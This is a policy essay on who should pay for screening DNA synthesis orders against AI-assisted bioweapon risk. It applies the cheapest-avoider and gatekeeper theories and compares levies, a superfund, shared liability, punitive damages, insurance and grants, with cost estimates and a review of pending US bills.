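For cases in which nobody knows who the cheapest avoider is, Calabresi suggested charging the party that could most easily find the cheapest avoider and pay it to act. Between AI developers and DNA suppliers, that party is probably the developers, because they are few and rich and their chief executives have already signed one letter together. This argument supports the objection better than the cheapest-avoider test does. Developers currently have little reason to make such payments, since asking Congress for a mandate is cheaper.

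Calabresi treated justice as a separate limit on what the law may do, so a critic can accept his economic case for charging the cheapest avoider and still object that the charge is unfair.

### Gatekeepers

Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is about third parties who can stop wrongdoing by refusing to cooperate with it, as an accountant can by refusing to certify false accounts. Kraakman set four conditions for making such people legally responsible:

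- The misconduct is serious, and punishing the wrongdoer does not deter it well enough.
- The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to intervene.
- The gatekeeper can prevent the misconduct reliably, even if the wrongdoer looks for somebody more willing.
- The law can get the gatekeeper to detect misconduct at a reasonable cost.

DNA suppliers clearly meet the first two, because prison may not deter someone prepared to start an epidemic, and a supplier that screens voluntarily can lose business to one that doesn't. They meet the third only if nearly all suppliers screen, which is the best argument for a mandate. Whether they meet the fourth depends on the disputed cost of reviewing flagged orders, but most published estimates are low enough.

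A developer of a closed model also meets the first condition and perhaps the second, but the third is harder to meet because a refused user can download an open-weight model. Kraakman distinguished gatekeepers who act like bouncers, turning people away, from those who act like chaperones, watching over a continuing relationship. A DNA supplier is mostly a bouncer, while a developer with access to a user's conversations could be a useful chaperone, and neither role replaces the other.

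Kraakman's four conditions give the AI companies their strongest theoretical support for making suppliers screen, but none of them concerns who should fund the checks. A legislator convinced that suppliers should screen and developers should contribute still needs a way to collect the developers' money.

### Six ways to pay

The proposals differ most in what has to happen before anybody pays.

| Method | Who pays first | What triggers payment |
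|---|---|---|
| Levy | AI developers | Selling or releasing a model |
| Cost-recovery fund | The largest developers, and perhaps large companies that adopt AI | Public spending that a government attributes to AI |
| Shared residual liability | Other leading AI firms | One firm owes more in damages than it can pay |
| Punitive damages | The developer that loses a lawsuit | A smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe |
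| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Releasing a model that requires cover |
| Public grants | Taxpayers | A supplier screening to the required standard |

### A levy on developers

Congress could charge developers an annual levy without waiting for an attack or a lawsuit, or proving what caused a particular harm. It could use the money to pay suppliers for each order they screen, or spend it on biodefense. It would mainly have to decide how much to raise and from whom.

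By the earlier rough estimate, screening would cost American suppliers and buyers $320 million a year. That estimate is based on RAND's European model and the market size that Hovde and colleagues cite. RAND's range for suppliers' costs ran from a ninth of its average to a little over three times the average. If the American estimate is equally uncertain, the cost could range from $36 million to $1.03 billion a year.

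For revenue, Reuters reported in August 2026, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualized figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July. The Business Times reported the same month that OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. Both are recent sales scaled up to a full year. Assume that only these two companies pay, on a combined revenue of $105 billion:

levy rate = screening cost ÷ developers' revenue

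| Assumption about cost | Amount per year | Share of the two companies' revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of the range | $36 million | 0.03% |
| Central estimate | $320 million | 0.3% |
| High end of the range | $1.03 billion | 1.0% |
| Central estimate, with developers paying a quarter | $80 million | 0.08% |

At the central rate, Anthropic would pay about $198 million a year and OpenAI about $122 million. If they passed all of it on to their customers, some of whom are biologists, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by 6 cents.

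The central rate is probably too high. It leaves out the revenue of Google, Meta, Microsoft and every other developer, and it assigns AI companies the full cost of screening, although suppliers had reasons to screen long before chatbots existed. Axios reported in late September, again citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, which would reduce the rate to 0.24 percent. On the other hand, annualized figures overstate what a fast-growing company has earned over the past year, and the calculation omits delayed and abandoned research, the largest cost in RAND's European estimate. Including the extra biodefense spending from the earlier invented example, between $70 million and $485 million, would bring the rate to between 0.4 and 0.8 percent.

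The leading developers could afford the levy even at the high end. A flat percentage of revenue would not make them more careful, but a rate that depended on their safeguards could. If Congress halved the rate for companies whose safeguards passed an independent test, Anthropic would save about $99 million a year at the central rate, enough to pay for a filter that added 1 percent to a computing bill of nearly $10 billion.

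The strongest objection to a levy on revenue is that revenue is a bad measure of biological risk. Most of what AI companies sell has nothing to do with biology. A developer that gives away an open-weight model might pay nothing, even though that kind of model has the safeguards that are easiest to remove. A university that publishes a biological design tool might also pay nothing. Foreign developers would pay only if they had American sales that the government could tax. The levy would raise money from the companies best able to pay, but it would charge for risk roughly and sometimes unfairly.

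### A fund modeled on climate laws

*Building an AI Superfund* (Frazier, 2024) uses Vermont's Climate Superfund Act as its model. That law applies to companies responsible for more than about a billion metric tons of greenhouse gases over roughly twenty years. Vermont adds up what climate change has cost the state, bills each company for its proportional share, and spends the money on repairing damage and preparing for more. The state does not have to prove that a company was careless.

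Frazier would extend the idea to AI developers and to large companies that adopt AI quickly. If advances in AI caused a rise in cyberattacks, for instance, developers would repay part of what governments spent on recovery. He thinks dividing the bill may be easier than it sounds because few companies make the most advanced models. He also thinks a developer that expects a bill could decide not to release a dangerous model.

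Biological attacks fit this approach badly. A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate whoever emits it, so a company's share of emissions is a reasonable guide to its share of the damage. But a billion conversations with AI models may do no harm before one helps someone start an epidemic, so a developer's size would reveal little about whether its model had helped the attacker. If the government divided the bill by size, a company would gain almost nothing from better safeguards.

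The fund would work better for repaying governments' extra spending on preparation. An agency could track the cost of updating screening software to detect AI-designed proteins and bill developers for it. It would still have to show how much of the work AI had made necessary, and Frazier himself calls fair and accurate apportionment a big "if". He expected companies to challenge Vermont's law on the grounds that it penalized conduct that was legal at the time and denied them due process. A levy on future sales would avoid the first objection.

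### Shared liability among AI firms

Lawsuits could make a developer pay for the harm its own model did, but only up to what the company owns. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, about 150 times the combined yearly revenue in the levy example. Damages on that scale would bankrupt a company and leave its victims mostly uncompensated. Such a company, which lawyers call "judgment-proof", also has no financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost ten times its assets or a thousand times.

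In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes making the rest of the industry pay what the responsible firm cannot. He borrows the idea from state insurance guaranty associations, through which American insurers cover the obligations of a failed competitor. Each AI firm's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula could estimate from its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

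Friedman wants firms to watch one another before anything goes wrong. They could share safety tools, agree on outside audits, or set up a mutual insurer that charges careless members more. Under this scheme, competitors would have had a financial reason to ask Anthropic why it took eleven months to notice that its biology filters were off for contractors, and to check their own systems for the same fault.

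A firm may take more risks if others share the cost. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible firm exhaust its own money first. He accepts that bankrupting a firm could sometimes be unwise, for example if it was close to a safety breakthrough, so he also considers a fixed threshold, with the other firms' payments treated as a loan. His formula needs work because it wouldn't reduce a company's payment for improving its biology filters, which doesn't change the computing power, model size or revenue used in the calculation.

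Proving that a firm is liable is the greater difficulty. Friedman acknowledges that his scheme has little effect if courts rarely hold the first firm liable. After a biological attack, investigators would have to identify the attacker, find the conversations with a particular model, and show that the model's answers made a difference. An open-weight model running on the attacker's own computer might leave no records with its developer. If the damage did reach $16 trillion, the whole industry would also run out of money.

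### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil argues that a developer would probably escape liability under ordinary negligence law if it had run the standard tests and someone then tricked its model into helping with a crime. It could escape liability even if its engineers had expected the safeguards to fail. He would instead apply strict liability, which makes people who use dynamite or keep tigers pay for any harm they cause, however careful they were.

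Even under strict liability, developers would be unable to pay the full damages from a catastrophe. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse. Suppose a chatbot helped someone make a toxin that injured ten people, and the evidence showed that the same help could have led to thousands of deaths. The developer would compensate the ten people and also pay punitive damages for the risk of those deaths.

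The arithmetic depends on how often such near misses happen. If there are 1,000 of them for every catastrophe, Weil calculates, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times larger than the most a developer could insure against. With only ten, they can account for one ten times larger. Suppose the limit is $50 billion. To make a developer take full account of a $16 trillion pandemic, courts would need to see 320 near misses for each pandemic:

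$16 trillion ÷ $50 billion = 320

This method works poorly in biology because there are few near misses. If developers don't expect small accidents to reach court, the threat of punitive damages won't change what they do before a large one. The US Supreme Court has also limited such awards, indicating in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. A developer that owed ten victims $10 million in total might therefore pay up to $90 million more, which is far too little to represent the risk of a pandemic.

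Weil acknowledges other limits. A court may be unable to collect from a foreign developer with no assets in the country where people were hurt. Lawsuits also work poorly when harm results from a long chain of causes, as it would in a biological attack. Developers could spend too little on safety research even if they expected to pay for all the harm they caused, because competitors would share the benefits.

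### Compulsory insurance

A government could require developers to buy insurance before releasing their most capable models. Like a levy, this would make them pay before any harm occurs. An insurer can charge a careless customer more or refuse to cover it, so insurance could also encourage developers to be more careful. It could do the same for DNA suppliers, which might get cheaper cover for passing NIST's tests.

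This insurance would be hard to price. Suppose a developer needs $10 billion of cover, and the insurer puts the yearly chance of having to pay it all at 1 in 1,000. Before expenses and profit, a fair premium would be $10 million a year. If the insurer's estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the fair premium could be anywhere from $1 million to $100 million. Car insurers can base their estimates on millions of accidents, but an insurer of biological risk would have almost no past cases to use. It would probably charge a high premium to protect itself, or exclude biological attacks from the policy.

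The required amount of insurance would also be arbitrary. Weil wants regulators to estimate the most harm each AI system is likely to cause, but he admits this requires better methods than anyone has. A $10 billion policy would cover less than 0.1 percent of a $16 trillion loss. In 1957, Congress capped what nuclear plant operators could owe after an accident. Weil rejects a similar cap for AI because, although it would help compensate victims of smaller accidents, it would give developers no reason to worry about the largest ones.

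Insurers would also have to decide whose policy pays. The developer, the researcher and the laboratory each know something about a project that the others don't, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Rethinking Insurance and Legal Responsibility for AI-Enabled Biology*. An infection that begins in one country can also harm people in several others. Courts are starting to consider AI companies' responsibility for less complicated harms. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a suit over a teenager's death. In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had failed to warn police about threats made on its platform before a mass shooting. If courts decide that developers must report dangerous users, developers' legal duties will be clearer, which will help insurers set prices. Suppliers would have a similar duty to report suspicious orders.

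### Grants to suppliers

Public grants are the simplest way to relieve suppliers, and they can pay for protection before anyone is hurt. But taxpayers would bear the cost, so grants would not resolve the complaint that developers shift costs onto others. Grants would also conflict with the original polluter-pays principle, which opposed subsidies for pollution control.

Suppliers might not keep much of the money. In the earlier example, buyers bore $4 of a $5 screening cost because suppliers raised their prices. If suppliers instead received a grant of $5 per order, competition would lead them to lower their prices, passing about $4 on to universities and drug companies. That might be welcome because it would protect research budgets, but a legislator who wanted to help DNA companies should expect them to keep only about $1 per order.

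The strongest objection to grants is that most of the money would pay for checks that large suppliers already do voluntarily. Congress could limit grants to small suppliers or to the cost of switching to a verified system, which would cost less and do more to get companies that don't screen to start. Congress would also have to decide whether Chinese suppliers that sell to Americans should qualify. Excluding them would favor domestic firms, but including them would send American public money to Chinese companies.

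Grants would not make AI developers any safer, but they could be combined with a levy, so that developers pay for the screening that suppliers do. The screening rules would not have to wait for agreement on the levy.

### Fees and funding in the bills

S. 3741, a U.S. Senate bill, contains no fee or levy on AI developers, no grants for DNA suppliers, and no sum of money for the work it assigns to the Commerce Department and NIST. It also doesn't reserve money from penalties to pay for screening. The closest it comes to a subsidy is the technical help it offers with ambiguous orders. NIST would also set up a "sandbox", a protected environment for testing biosecurity tools and ways of governing biotechnology. Better tools could eventually save suppliers money.

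In August, Representatives August Pfluger and Chrissy Houlahan introduced a House bill, which appears to be H.R. 10197. ChinaTalk describes it as narrower than the Senate bill, keeping mandatory screening and the federal list of dangerous sequences but dropping the sandbox and the government-wide review. Without the review, it would also lack the Senate bill's search for gaps in biosecurity research funding. ChinaTalk's short description mentions no fees or supplier grants, but that is only weak evidence that the bill has none.

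The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 3029* (2026), the bill that would not require suppliers to do anything, contains the only specific sum. It would authorize $5 million a year for NIST from 2027 to 2031, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. That is about 0.005 percent of the revenue in the levy example, so developers could pay for NIST's work under the bill through a charge too small for their customers to notice.

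If the sponsors merge S. 3741 and H.R. 10197 in the next Congress, as NTI has urged, they could add a levy. The Constitution requires bills for raising revenue to begin in the House, so the levy would be less open to legal challenge in a House bill than in Cotton and Klobuchar's Senate bill.
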